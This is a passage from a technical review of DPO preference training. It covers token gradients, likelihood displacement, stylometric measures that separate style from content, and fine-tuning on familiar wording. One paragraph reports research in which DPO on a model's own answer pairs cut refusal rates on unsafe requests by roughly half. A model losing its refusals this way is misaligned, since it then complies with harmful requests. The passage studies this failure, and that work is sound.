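Familiarity affects training token by token. At each position, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and softmax converts the logits to probabilities. Raising the log-probability of a token that has probability $p$ pushes its logit up in proportion to $1-p$ and pushes every other logit down in proportion to that token's own probability. A token with a probability of 0.05 therefore gets an upward push of 0.95, nearly ten times the 0.1 that a token with a probability of 0.9 gets. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) shows that DPO applies this push at every position of the chosen answer and the reverse at every position of the rejected one, both multiplied by the pair's weight.

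*Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the same effect as a division by the answer's probability. The effect on each token is still bounded, because the quantity being divided also shrinks with the probability. For one token, that quantity is $p(1-p)$, and dividing by $p$ leaves $1-p$, which never exceeds one. A token with probability 0.0001 therefore gets only a slightly larger push than one with probability 0.05.

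The imbalance is large in reinforcement learning, which uses the same token gradients. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports that tokens with probabilities below 0.2 produced a gradient about four times as large as the full gradient, while tokens above 0.8 produced a gradient half as large. (A part can exceed the whole because contributions from different tokens partly cancel.) *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) derives the same pattern and treats it as a problem to correct. But in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), leaving improbable tokens out of training made the results worse, so those tokens are also useful for training.

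A token can be improbable because the model would have phrased the answer differently or because it would have made a different claim. Suppose a model usually answers the rice question with a list. If the chosen answer is also a list, most of its tokens are predictable, and the largest push may well fall on "75", where the model would have written "70". If the chosen answer is in plain prose, the model also gets large pushes on "Each" and "so", which have nothing to do with the arithmetic.

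Some of those pushes cancel. The plain correct and plain wrong answers begin with the same words, and for identical tokens after identical text, the two terms of the gradient are equal and opposite. The pushes therefore cancel until one answer has "75" and the other has "70". Real answers usually diverge within a few words, and after that, unfamiliar wording in both answers leaves large pushes that average out only over many pairs. Familiar wording would then help by reducing noise, but this is a conjecture because the reinforcement-learning measurements don't separate wording tokens from content tokens.

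When pairs come from an unavailable model, Rafailov and colleagues recommended first training the reference model to imitate the chosen answers. This reduces the problem by making the wording of those answers more probable before DPO begins.

### Changing one answer changes others

The same weights produce every answer, so a step on one pair also moves text outside it. For a small step with learning rate $\eta$, the log-probability of any other answer $y'$ to any prompt $x'$ changes by approximately

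$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\approx\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big\langle\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x'),\;\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big\rangle$$

where the angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two gradients point the same way. An answer gains probability if it resembles the chosen answer more than the rejected one, as measured by these gradients. The resemblance can lie in the claims or in the phrasing.

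Ren tracked this spread in open models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, first while training them simply to imitate good answers. Rephrased versions of an answer became more likely early in training and less likely later. Good answers to *other* training questions kept becoming more likely even when paired with the wrong prompt. Ren suggests that this contributes to some hallucinations. The effect also means that a style shared by all the chosen answers can build up across prompts while their unrelated facts do not.

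DPO adds downward pushes, and their effect depends on how likely the rejected text was. Once the two answers have diverged, the model meets rejected tokens at positions where no chosen token takes up the freed probability. Suppose three tokens are possible at such a position, and one step of size 1 pushes one of them down:

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the step | 80% | 19% | 1% |
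| After pushing down C | 88% | 11% | 0.2% |
| After pushing down A | 73% | 26% | 1% |

Lowering the probability of C, which the model almost never generated, also lowers the probability of B and raises that of the output the model already favoured. Ren calls this the squeezing effect. Lowering the probability of A instead allows B to become more likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes the same concentration on high-confidence outputs, with the most severe suppression in regions that were already improbable.

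A model's own rejected answers consist mostly of tokens it finds likely, so they produce the second outcome more often. Rejected answers from outside contain more tokens like C. This difference could explain why Pan and colleagues got better results after mixing in a few rejected answers from the model itself. The advantage comes from familiar *rejected* text, so it would exist even if the chosen answers came from elsewhere.

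### When chosen answers lose probability

In the GPT-2 run, the average log-probability of the chosen answers fell from −247 to −308, while that of the rejected answers fell from −259 to −437. The loss depends only on the gap between the two, so it can decrease while both answers become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this likelihood displacement. It remains an open problem, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven earlier works that report it.

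Setting $y'=y_w$ in the formula for spread shows when it happens. With a single pair, the chosen answer loses probability if

$$\big\langle\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x),\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big\rangle>\big\lVert\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big\rVert^2$$

The two gradients have to point in similar directions, and the rejected answer's gradient has to be larger. Razin and colleagues turned a condition of this form into the CHES score, which replaces the gradients with sums of the model's hidden states, the internal vectors it uses to predict each token. They ranked UltraFeedback pairs by this score and trained on groups of 512 from different parts of the ranking. Chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict how much probability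 the chosen answers lost. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer was often longer, so length is also a factor here.

Displacement is harmful when the probability moves to worse answers, and Razin and colleagues showed that this can happen. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, on one prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and the tokens that gained probability included "Yes", the opposite answer.

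They then tried to make chat models refuse unsafe requests more often, using pairs of each model's own answers. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Pairs written by other models and labelled by people caused no displacement.

This is a reason not to assume that a model's own answers are safe, but the drop in refusals didn't happen because the model wrote them. Training on only the 5% of the model's own pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores also prevented the drop. Those pairs more often paired a refusal with an answer that complied. A clearer difference between the two answers helped, and in this case the useful difference was in content.

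In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove that a training step raises an answer's probability if the answer wins more comparisons in the data than the model currently predicts. At the start, the model gives each answer in a pair an even chance of winning, so any answer that wins most of its comparisons should gain probability. The theorem treats answers as if training could adjust each one's probability separately. When they trained on one pair, the chosen answer did gain probability, but so did an answer with a similar meaning. When they took a step on a whole dataset, many chosen answers lost probability, which they attribute to interference between related answers.

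The loss does not determine how much total probability the model gives to the answers in the dataset. A model could halve the probability of every one of them, give the remainder to answers outside the dataset, and have exactly the same loss. Pairs taken from the model's own output at least compare answers it is likely to write. Pairs from elsewhere may provide no direct signal about those answers, so what happens to them depends on how the effects of training on other answers spread.

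In their test with a language model, Kim and colleagues replaced UltraFeedback's chosen answers with the best of Tulu-3-8B-SFT's own samples. The resulting model won 52.7% of comparisons against one trained on the original pairs, and a second round with new samples raised that to 58.6%. The test doesn't isolate the benefit of familiar wording, because the replacements were picked for high reward, so quality and familiarity rose together. The second round also added training.

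### The 3D-Properties account

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024), which predates most of this work, offers an explanation of why training on a model's own pairs works better. It describes three tendencies of DPO: the probability of rejected answers falls drastically, training degrades into suppressing those answers, and probability spreads to answers outside the data. By this account, a faster fall does more damage, and the probability of a model's own answers falls more slowly because they start out more likely.

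Part of the theory rests on a misleading derivative. Yan and colleagues differentiate the loss with respect to the rejected answer's probability, and the result grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. But training changes the model's weights, and a given change in weights moves a tiny probability by only a tiny amount. The two factors cancel, so the DPO gradient counts the chosen and rejected answers equally. In their appendix, Yan and colleagues do the calculation for individual tokens and find pushes of similar size on the chosen and rejected answers.

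An imbalance can still develop as the probabilities change. When a chosen token's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, its push shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1, but when a rejected token's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.1, its push grows from 0.5 to 0.9. A chosen token's log-probability also can't rise above zero, while a rejected token's can fall without limit.

Yan and colleagues first tested the account on a small network with four prompts and ten possible answers. They gave "on-policy" answers a starting probability of 0.12 and "off-policy" answers 0.02. Training worked best when both the chosen and rejected answers started at 0.12. These answers have no wording, so the result concerns only probability.

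They then trained two models from the Chinese company Baichuan on problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. For the own pairs, Baichuan2-33B wrote eight solutions per problem, and GPT-4 picked the best and worst with the official solution at hand. The outside chosen answers were the official solutions, and the outside rejected answers came from Qwen1.5-7B. These are the percentages of test answers to which GPT-4 gave full marks, on MATH and on a second test, SuperCLUE-Math:

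| Chosen answers | Rejected answers | 13B, MATH | 13B, SuperCLUE | 33B, MATH | 33B, SuperCLUE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No DPO | No DPO | 6.0 | 46.3 | 25.7 | 79.5 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | 7.9 | 52.8 | 29.9 | 80.2 |
| Official | Baichuan2-33B | 4.8 | 47.9 | 29.2 | 72.2 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen1.5-7B | 4.3 | 41.2 | 28.2 | 74.8 |
| Official | Qwen1.5-7B | 3.2 | 39.5 | 28.6 | 80.2 |

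Pairs written entirely by Baichuan2-33B were best or joint best in every column. But for the larger model, they beat pairs written entirely by outside sources by 1.3 points on one test and tied with them on the other.

Yan and colleagues trained the 13B model on answers reused from the 33B model, because the 13B model wrote too few good ones and both models had been trained on the same data. The clearest gains in the table therefore come from text that resembled on-policy data but was written by another model. The 13B model did assign these solutions a higher average log-probability than the official ones (−0.92 versus −1.68 per token). But a stronger model had written them, so their quality could also explain the gain.

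A more basic confound is that the style contrast within pairs increases whenever familiarity falls. Baichuan wrote both answers in the Baichuan-Baichuan pairs, but in the other three sets the chosen and rejected answers come from different sources. A set in which Qwen wrote both answers would have helped separate familiarity from style contrast.

The log-probabilities suggest that the contrast between the answers' sources mattered. When both answers in a pair came from the same author, the 13B model's log-probability gap between chosen and rejected answers widened by 0.009 per token. When official solutions were paired with Baichuan answers, it widened by 0.36, about 40 times as much. The model had learned to tell the two sources apart, but its MATH scores fell.

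The same figures are evidence against displacement as the explanation. Chosen answers lost probability only with the single-author pairs, which gave the best results, and gained probability with the other three sets. Rejected answers did lose probability most slowly with the single-author pairs, as the account predicts, but that could also be because the two answers read alike, which would make their probabilities harder to separate.

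### A policy with two features

A much simpler model makes the effect of contrast exact. Give each answer a style score $s(y)$ and a content score $c(y)$, and let training change only two weights, $a$ and $b$, both zero at the start:

$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+a\,s(y)+b\,c(y)-\log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one and cancels when the loss compares two answers. If $\Delta s$ and $\Delta c$ are the chosen answer's scores minus the rejected answer's, the margin is $\beta(a\,\Delta s+b\,\Delta c)$. The first step, with every pair weighted by one half, is

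$$a\leftarrow\tfrac{\eta\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta s],\qquad b\leftarrow\tfrac{\eta\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta c]$$

Suppose an outside model writes all the chosen answers in its own style, so $\Delta s$ is +1 in every pair. The chosen answer's content is better in 70% of pairs ($\Delta c=+1$) and worse in 30% ($\Delta c=-1$). Then $\Delta s$ averages 1 and $\Delta c$ averages $0.7-0.3=0.4$, so the first step moves the style weight 2.5 times as far as the content weight.

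If one author writes both answers, with the same 70–30 split in content and style differences that average zero, the content weight moves as far as before and the style weight doesn't move on average. If a biased judge instead picks the answer with the higher style score in 60% of pairs, the average style difference becomes 0.2, and the style weight moves half as far as the content weight.

The contrast hinders content learning more as training continues. Style identifies the chosen answer in every outside pair, so the style weight keeps growing and the pairs lose their influence. The content weight levels off at $\ln(7/3)/(2\beta)$, or about 4.2 with $\beta=0.1$. It reaches twice that value with single-author pairs whose style differences are unrelated to content.

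Familiarity has no effect in this example because adding the same amount to both style scores leaves $\Delta s$ unchanged. The model therefore learns the same from two lists as from two passages of plain prose, whichever it normally writes. Any benefit from familiar wording itself must come from factors the example omits, such as larger updates to improbable tokens and the way updates spread through shared weights.

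The example also gives style and content differences the same size. In real answers, a change of layout can affect dozens of tokens while an arithmetic error affects two. If the style difference were 3 instead of 1, the first step would move the style weight 7.5 times as far as the content weight. The example also starts from separate scores for style and content, which someone would first have to measure in real text.

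## How can style be measured apart from content?

The two-feature example gave every answer a style score and a content score, but real text has no such scores, so researchers have to compute them. Most of the tools come from stylometry, the statistical measurement of writing style, which scholars developed to settle who wrote disputed texts. Stylometrists look for features that stay constant when an author changes subject. An experimenter working with preference data needs a slightly different measure, one that changes when the rice answer goes from prose to a list but not when 750 g becomes 700 g.

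### Counting common words

The simplest method counts function words, such as "the", "of" and "and", which serve a grammatical role and have little to do with the subject. Writers use these words constantly and find it hard to control how often. In a classic case from 1963, Mosteller and Wallace used the frequencies of 70 function words to decide whether James Madison or Alexander Hamilton wrote twelve disputed *Federalist Papers* (described in *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?*, Suddaby and Ross, 2026).

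Burrows's Delta, which John Burrows introduced in 2002, turns the counts into a distance between two texts or collections of texts. Let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be the frequencies of word $i$ in the two texts, and let $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ be the mean and standard deviation of that word's frequency across a larger collection. For $n$ common words,

$$\Delta(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}-\frac{y_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right|=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|x_i-y_i|}{\sigma_i}$$

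Stein and Argamon point out in *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta* that the mean cancels, so the larger collection matters only through $\sigma_i$. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ stops very common words from dominating the total.

Delta can measure stylistic familiarity if one of the two texts is a large sample of the trained model's own answers. The invented example below shows how often three words occur per 100 words of text.

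| Word | $\sigma$ | Trained model | Source A | Source B | A's difference ÷ $\sigma$ | B's difference ÷ $\sigma$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the | 1.2 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| and | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| you | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

Averaging each of the last two columns gives a Delta of 0.47 for source A and 1.53 for source B, so source A is closer to the model's style. A Delta value is meaningful only in comparison with others. Using 200 words, Suddaby and Ross found a Delta of 0.642 between *Frankenstein* and Mary Shelley's other novels, 0.840 between it and the novels of her father, William Godwin, and 0.938 between it and the prose of her husband, Percy.

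Topic affects how often a text uses the word "you". If the model's sample contained mostly advice and source B's mostly history, part of B's distance would come from the questions. Suddaby and Ross removed pronouns for this reason, along with any word missing from more than 30% of the texts. Topic can still affect the remaining function words. Wang's survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023, since updated) cites a Greek newspaper corpus in which topic significantly affected four of ten frequent function words. In *Outliers or Key Profiles?* (2016), Evert, Jannidis and colleagues grouped 75 German novels by author and found that almost every version of Delta eventually got worse as the word list grew beyond about 2,000 words. They suspect that the rarer words reflect subject more than author.

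With preference data, having both sources answer the same prompts removes much of the topic problem. Short answers are a harder problem because their word rates vary more by chance. If "the" makes up 5% of a model's words, its rate in a single 200-word answer will vary by about 1.5 percentage points, which is more than the $\sigma$ of 1.2 in the example. Over a thousand such answers, this variation falls to about 0.05 points. Delta is therefore a reasonable way to compare all the chosen answers in a dataset with the model's own output, but it is close to useless for measuring the style contrast in a single pair.

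### Letters, grammar and layout

Character n-grams are runs of $n$ consecutive characters. "Let's work" begins with the 3-grams "Let", "et'" and "t's". A text contains many more of them than words, and they reflect punctuation, spelling and word endings. They also reflect the subject, because an answer about rice repeats "ric" and "ice". Wang cites a controlled experiment in which a classifier based on 3-grams fell from 100% to 44.6% accuracy when the researchers swapped the training and test domains.

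A style measure that picks up some content can still distinguish authors. In *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry*, Iakovlev and Littvay (2026) studied reports by named analysts at the US Congressional Research Service. Reports by the same analyst on different topics had an average similarity of 0.83, compared with 0.72 for reports by different analysts on the same topic, where 1 means identical 3-gram proportions. But some analysts' work split into separate clusters, most plausibly because short and long reports follow different templates. A chat model's templates are part of its style, but they also depend on the task, since lists suit recipes but not condolences.

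Style can be measured by counting grammatical features and ignoring vocabulary. Douglas Biber's inventory, the best known, has 67 such features, including passives and subordinate clauses. In practice, grammatical measures often retain some vocabulary. *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose* (Janicijevic, 2026) represents each word by its part of speech and grammatical role, but also keeps its dictionary form, which a classifier can still use to identify the topic. Grammar alone can also be a weak signal. Wang notes that in a 2018 study often cited as evidence that syntax is independent of topic, syntactic features were outperformed on three of four tasks.

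Layout is the easiest aspect of style to measure because a short program can count the bullets, headings and bold phrases in an answer without interpreting the text. But an answer that makes eight points will usually have more bullets than one that makes three, so a bullet count partly measures how much content the answer covers.

### Learned style embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, arranged so that similar texts get similar numbers. Style embeddings differ mainly in which texts their developers trained the network to treat as similar. For LUAR, these were texts by the same Reddit user. This works well for identifying authors, but people return to their favourite subjects, so the network can learn those too. *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (2022) addressed this by giving the network two posts by one author from different conversations,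 and a third by someone else from the same conversation as the first. The network has to match the two posts by the same author, so matching by topic gives the wrong answer. StyleDistance goes further by training on synthetic examples that differ in style but have nearly the same content.

*STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compares 40 models on 96 datasets. In one kind of test, a model must put texts in the same stylistic order as a set of reference texts. Every such test has a version with a distractor that shares the topic but not the style. For example, a version with the rice problem could start from an answer about train times written as a list, with a list about rice and a plain answer about train times as the possible matches. A good style embedding would match the two lists. The benchmark also tests how well each model finds other texts by the same author.

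| Model | Ordering by style | Finding the author |
| --- | --- | --- |
| StyleDistance | 44.0 | 49.6 |
| LUAR (CRUD version) | 19.8 | 77.6 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2, an embedding of meaning | 14.6 | 49.0 |
| Function words | 14.5 | 43.1 |

LUAR is far better than StyleDistance at identifying authors but less than half as good at ordering texts by style. The semantic embedding identifies authors about as well as StyleDistance, presumably because each author tends to return to the same subjects. Anyone choosing a style measure for preference data should therefore rely on the distractor tests and ignore the authorship scores. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) reports the same confusion of content with style in 319 student posts. A general semantic embedding separated the students fairly well, which the paper attributes to content,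 though StyleDistance separated them better.

*Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) compares six embeddings and finds that StyleDistance, which was explicitly trained for content independence, correlates almost perfectly with SADIRI, which was not. The paper concludes that SADIRI is organised around style. That may be right, but the two embeddings would also correlate if both encoded content in the same way. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) proposes training separate networks for style and content, with a third component to keep them independent. Whether style and content can be completely separated is still an open question, according to *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025).

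### Naming the model behind an answer

Another approach measures how easily a classifier can tell one model's answers from another's, without defining style. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, using the same prompts. They fine-tuned a text-embedding model on 10,000 answers from each model to identify the source, then tested it on the rest. The classifier was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

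To find out which features let a classifier identify the model behind each answer, the researchers altered the answers and trained a new classifier on each altered set. GPT-4o mini rewrote the answers for the last three rows.

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Original answers | 97.1 |
| Words only, without punctuation or layout | 95.1 |
| The same words in random order | 88.9 |
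| The same letters in random order | 39.1 |
| Layout only, with the text replaced by "xxx" | 73.1 |
| Paraphrases | 91.4 |
| Chinese translations | 91.8 |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1 |

The classifier reaches 88.9% accuracy from scrambled words alone and 73.1% from layout alone, so the cues overlap and these figures can't be read as each cue's share of the signature. Because a classifier can use one cue when another is removed, a small drop in accuracy after removing a feature shows only that the remaining features were almost enough without it.

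The word-order result suggests that much of the signature lies in vocabulary. A simpler classifier that counted only single words and pairs of adjacent words reached 85.5%. Its most useful clues included stylistic words and phrases, such as "certainly" and "overall" for ChatGPT, and "according to" and "based on" for Claude. But scrambled answers also keep their nouns, numbers and names. Because the models answered the same prompts, the classifier can't use the subject of the question, though it can still use differences in the answers' content.

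Instructions about format only slightly reduced the classifier's accuracy at identifying which model wrote an answer. With four smaller open models, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.0% when the prompt asked for one paragraph of at most 100 words, and to 91.4% when it asked for plain text. Models from one family were harder to tell apart. Accuracy was 59.8% for four sizes of Qwen2.5, where guessing would give 25%. When Sun, Yin and colleagues took two sets of answers from one Llama model with different sampling settings, accuracy was at most 59.6%, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Pairs sampled from a single model therefore contain almost no information about authorship, which matters for whether [a model can solve preference pairs by recognising the author].

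The signature also passes from one model to another through training. Sun, Yin and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and a classifier told the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. The copies may have learned the other models' wording, their habits in what to include and emphasize, or both.

### What survives a paraphrase

If paraphrasing replaced style and kept content, the classifier's 91.4% accuracy on paraphrased text would mean that it relied on content. Sun, Yin and colleagues lean towards that view and conclude that meaning matters more than exact word choice. Their best evidence is the classifier's 58.1% accuracy on one-paragraph summaries, which is almost three times the rate of guessing even though the summaries lose the layout and most of the original phrasing.

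Alternatively, the paraphraser may have left some of the style in place. The instruction required GPT-4o mini to preserve the meaning, but did not require it to change the order of points, the length or the tone. The Chinese translations contain almost none of the original words, but they can still keep a list format or a chatty opening.

In *A Ship of Theseus*, Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023) tested how paraphrasing affects an authorship classifier trained only on original texts by people and six language models. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.77 on the original texts to 0.33 after one paraphrase by ChatGPT. It mostly attributed the paraphrased texts to ChatGPT, and when the researchers counted ChatGPT as the correct author, the score fell by only 6.9%. Their separate measurements of style and content also showed that paraphrasing changed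 style much more than content.

The two studies used different models and paraphrasers, so their results can't be subtracted from each other, but they are consistent. A paraphrase replaces most of the familiar surface features with the paraphraser's own, but it leaves traces that a retrained classifier can find. Some of those traces are probably style and some content. Researchers who paraphrase preference data therefore have to check both that the content stayed the same and that the style changed.

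### High accuracy without style

Test sets built to rule out topic can fail to do so. Wang cites a benchmark labelled "cross-topic" on which a model using only content words scored 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Style or Content?*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to identify English translations of the Bible, which express the same passages in different styles. To control how much content could help the classifiers, they varied how many passages the translations had in common.

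Their overlap parameter is

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{I(C;S)}{H(S)}$$

where $C$ is the passage and $S$ is the translation. $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about the translation before seeing anything, and $I(C;S)$ is how much of that uncertainty disappears once the passage is known. Suppose two translations contribute 100 passages each, and 40 of those passages appear in both. Before looking at a text, the translation is a coin toss, so $H(S)$ is 1 bit. Knowing the passage settles the matter for the 60% of texts whose passage appears in only one translation, and leaves a coin toss for the other 40%. So $I(C;S)$ is 0.6 bits and $\alpha$ is 0.4. At $\alpha=0$ a classifier could name the translation from content alone, and at $\alpha=1$ content is no help.

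These are the accuracies with two translations, in percent:

| Overlap in training | Tested at $\alpha=0$ | Tested at $\alpha=1$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $\alpha=0$ | 94.9 | 55.3 |
| $\alpha=0.4$ | 84.2 | 75.5 |
| $\alpha=1$ | 87.4 | 86.7 |

The classifier with the highest score in the table had learned the least about style. It did little better than guessing when the translations it was tested on all covered the same passages. The classifier trained on translations of the same passages never scored as high, but its score was about the same in both tests.

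The test passages were new to every classifier, so memorising passages can't explain the 94.9%. Liu, Du and colleagues assigned the unshared passages in sequence, which probably gave each translation its own stretch of the Bible, with its own people and events. A classifier could learn those and recognise them in new passages.

They also tested whether the classifiers' internal representations contained information about content, by using them to match a passage in one translation with the same passage in another. The match succeeded more than 70% of the time for classifiers trained at $\alpha=0$ and less than 10% at $\alpha=1$. With full overlap, training gradually removed content information because it was no longer useful.

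The collapse in accuracy was less complete with more translations. With five, the accuracy of the classifier trained without overlap fell from 96.0% to 52.1%. This was still above the 20% expected from guessing, so the classifier had learned some style along with the shortcut. All the results come from one type of classifier and one book.

How $\alpha$ applies to preference data depends on what counts as content. If content means the prompt, overlap is complete, because the chosen and rejected answers respond to the same one. The five chat models in the *Idiosyncrasies* experiment also had complete overlap in this sense. If content means the exact claims in an answer, overlap is close to zero, because two independently written answers rarely make all the same claims. Liu, Du and colleagues treat passages as either identical or different, so $\alpha$ cannot represent two answers that mostly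 agree. High accuracy in telling chosen from rejected answers could therefore come from style or content, even when both answers in each pair respond to the same prompt.

### How predictable is the text to the model?

The measures so far describe a text, or compare it with other texts. Perplexity brings in the trained model directly. For a model $M$, a prompt $x$ and an answer $\hat y$ of $N$ tokens, let $p_t$ be the probability that the model gives to token $t$ after the prompt and all the earlier tokens. Perplexity is then

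$$\mathrm{PPL}_M(\hat y\mid x)=(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_N)^{-1/N}=e^{-(\log p_1+\log p_2+\cdots+\log p_N)/N}$$

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. For the 13B Baichuan model, solutions from a larger Baichuan model had a perplexity of about 2.5, while the official solutions had a perplexity of about 5.4.

Dividing by $N$ removes the direct length penalty in summed log-probabilities, but it doesn't separate style from content. If a model gives 19 tokens of a 20-token answer a probability of 0.9 each and the remaining token a probability of 0.01, the answer's perplexity is 1.39, whether the unlikely token belongs to a fact the model hasn't learned or to an opening it would rarely use. An answer can therefore have high perplexity because its content is hard, and a wrong answer can have low perplexity because the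 model would have made the same mistake.

Style also changes how hard the content is to predict. An answer to the rice problem that spells out its steps spreads the difficulty over several easy lines, while an answer that goes straight to 750 g puts all of it on one number. Repetition also lowers perplexity, because a sentence that restates an earlier one is easy to predict.

A model can assign low perplexity to text it would be unlikely to write. In *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Ren, Chen and Liu (2025) found that Mistral-7B assigned a perplexity of 4.94 to deliberately redundant answers to commonsense questions and 5.55 to direct answers, even though it was very unlikely to write redundantly itself. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each token from the ones before it, so a text can have low perplexity if the model predicts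 it well once it is under way, even if the model would rarely start writing that way.

Their alternative, self-aligned perplexity, shows the model an example of its own writing first. The model answers a small set of questions, typically 50. To score a candidate answer to question $x_i$, the experimenter puts the model's answer to the *next* question, $M(x_{i+1})$, into the prompt, tells the model to follow that style strictly, and computes the perplexity of the candidate:

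$$\mathrm{PPL}^{\text{self}}_M(x_i,\hat y_i)=\mathrm{PPL}_M\big(\hat y_i\mid \mathrm{Prompt}(x_i,\,M(x_{i+1}))\big)$$

The last question is paired with the answer to the first. Using another question's answer keeps the model from copying the solution. Each answer source's score is the average over the set.

To show that the example matters, Ren, Chen and Liu replaced the model's own answer with examples in three fixed styles. These are Mistral-7B's perplexities on the commonsense questions:

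| Candidate answer | No example | Step-by-step example | Direct example | Redundant example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step by step | 4.48 | 3.70 | 4.85 | 4.33 |
| Direct | 5.55 | 4.12 | 4.77 | 4.46 |
| Redundant | 4.94 | 4.33 | 5.62 | 4.33 |

Without an example, direct answers have the highest perplexity. After a direct example, they have the lowest, though only by 0.08. After a redundant example, redundant and step-by-step answers are nearly tied. So the example shifts the measure in favor of its own style, sometimes only just enough to change the order.

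Self-aligned perplexity can't remove the effect of the content's difficulty. A list in the prompt makes bullets more likely, but it doesn't teach the model that 300 divided by 4 is 75. Ren, Chen and Liu want their measure to reflect the model's reasoning patterns as well as its style, and they define familiarity as the average *semantic* similarity between a candidate and the answers the model might give. Self-aligned perplexity may be a good way to choose training data, but a good result wouldn't show that wording was the reason.

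Both measures are more informative when an experimenter compares two wordings of the same claims. The two wordings then share much of the content's difficulty, and most of the remaining difference in their scores comes from wording. Layout that spells out intermediate steps is an exception, because it changes which parts of the content the model has to predict unaided. The comparison doesn't show whether the lower-perplexity wording also makes better training data.

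| Measure | What it captures | Main leak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Function words and Delta | Habits of grammar and phrasing across a dataset | Genre and topic; too noisy for single answers |
| Character n-grams | Spelling, punctuation, word endings | Topic words and document templates |
| Syntax counts | Sentence construction | Genre, and vocabulary if words stay attached |
| Layout counts | Lists, headings, bold text, length | Number of points made; type of task |
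| Style embeddings | Many stylistic habits at once | Authors' favourite topics, depending on training |
| Source classifiers | Anything that distinguishes the sources | Each source's choice of content |
| Perplexity | How predictable a text is to one model | Difficult content; repetition and spelled-out steps |
| Self-aligned perplexity | Predictability after a sample of the model's own writing | Difficult content; shared reasoning |

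## Does training work better on familiar wording when the content stays the same?

Most experiments that change an answer's wording and try to keep its content fixed use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate one answer per prompt. This makes familiarity easier to study, because the model can't learn from a difference in style between a chosen and a rejected answer. But the results may not carry over to DPO, which trains on pairs of answers and in which much of what the two answers share cancels out.

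### GPT-4's answers and their paraphrases

The idea that models learn better from familiar text comes largely from Ren, Wu and Liu's *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024). They had noticed that small models often improve more by imitating answers from GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet than by imitating human ones. After training on human solutions to 1,000 grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, Mistral-7B-Instruct solved 43.4% of the test problems, barely more than the 41.3% it solved without training. After training on GPT-4's solutions, it solved 59.7%. GPT-4's solutions were also more predictable to Mistral, with a perplexity of 2.35 compared with 4.54 for the human ones.

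But GPT-4's solutions were 40% longer, so training on them may have worked better because they explained more. To remove that difference, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase its own answers. For each question, they measured the perplexity of both versions under the model to be trained. They put the more predictable version in one training set and the less predictable version in another. They used 1,000 examples each from GSM8K, the algebra problems in MATH, and ECQA, a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions. The first two number columns below give test accuracy in percent, and the last two give the perplexity of the training answers.

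| Model and task | Accuracy, more predictable set | Accuracy, less predictable set | Perplexity, more predictable set | Perplexity, less predictable set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 60.0 | 54.7 | 2.20 | 5.58 |
| Mistral, algebra | 30.3 | 23.1 | 2.10 | 4.66 |
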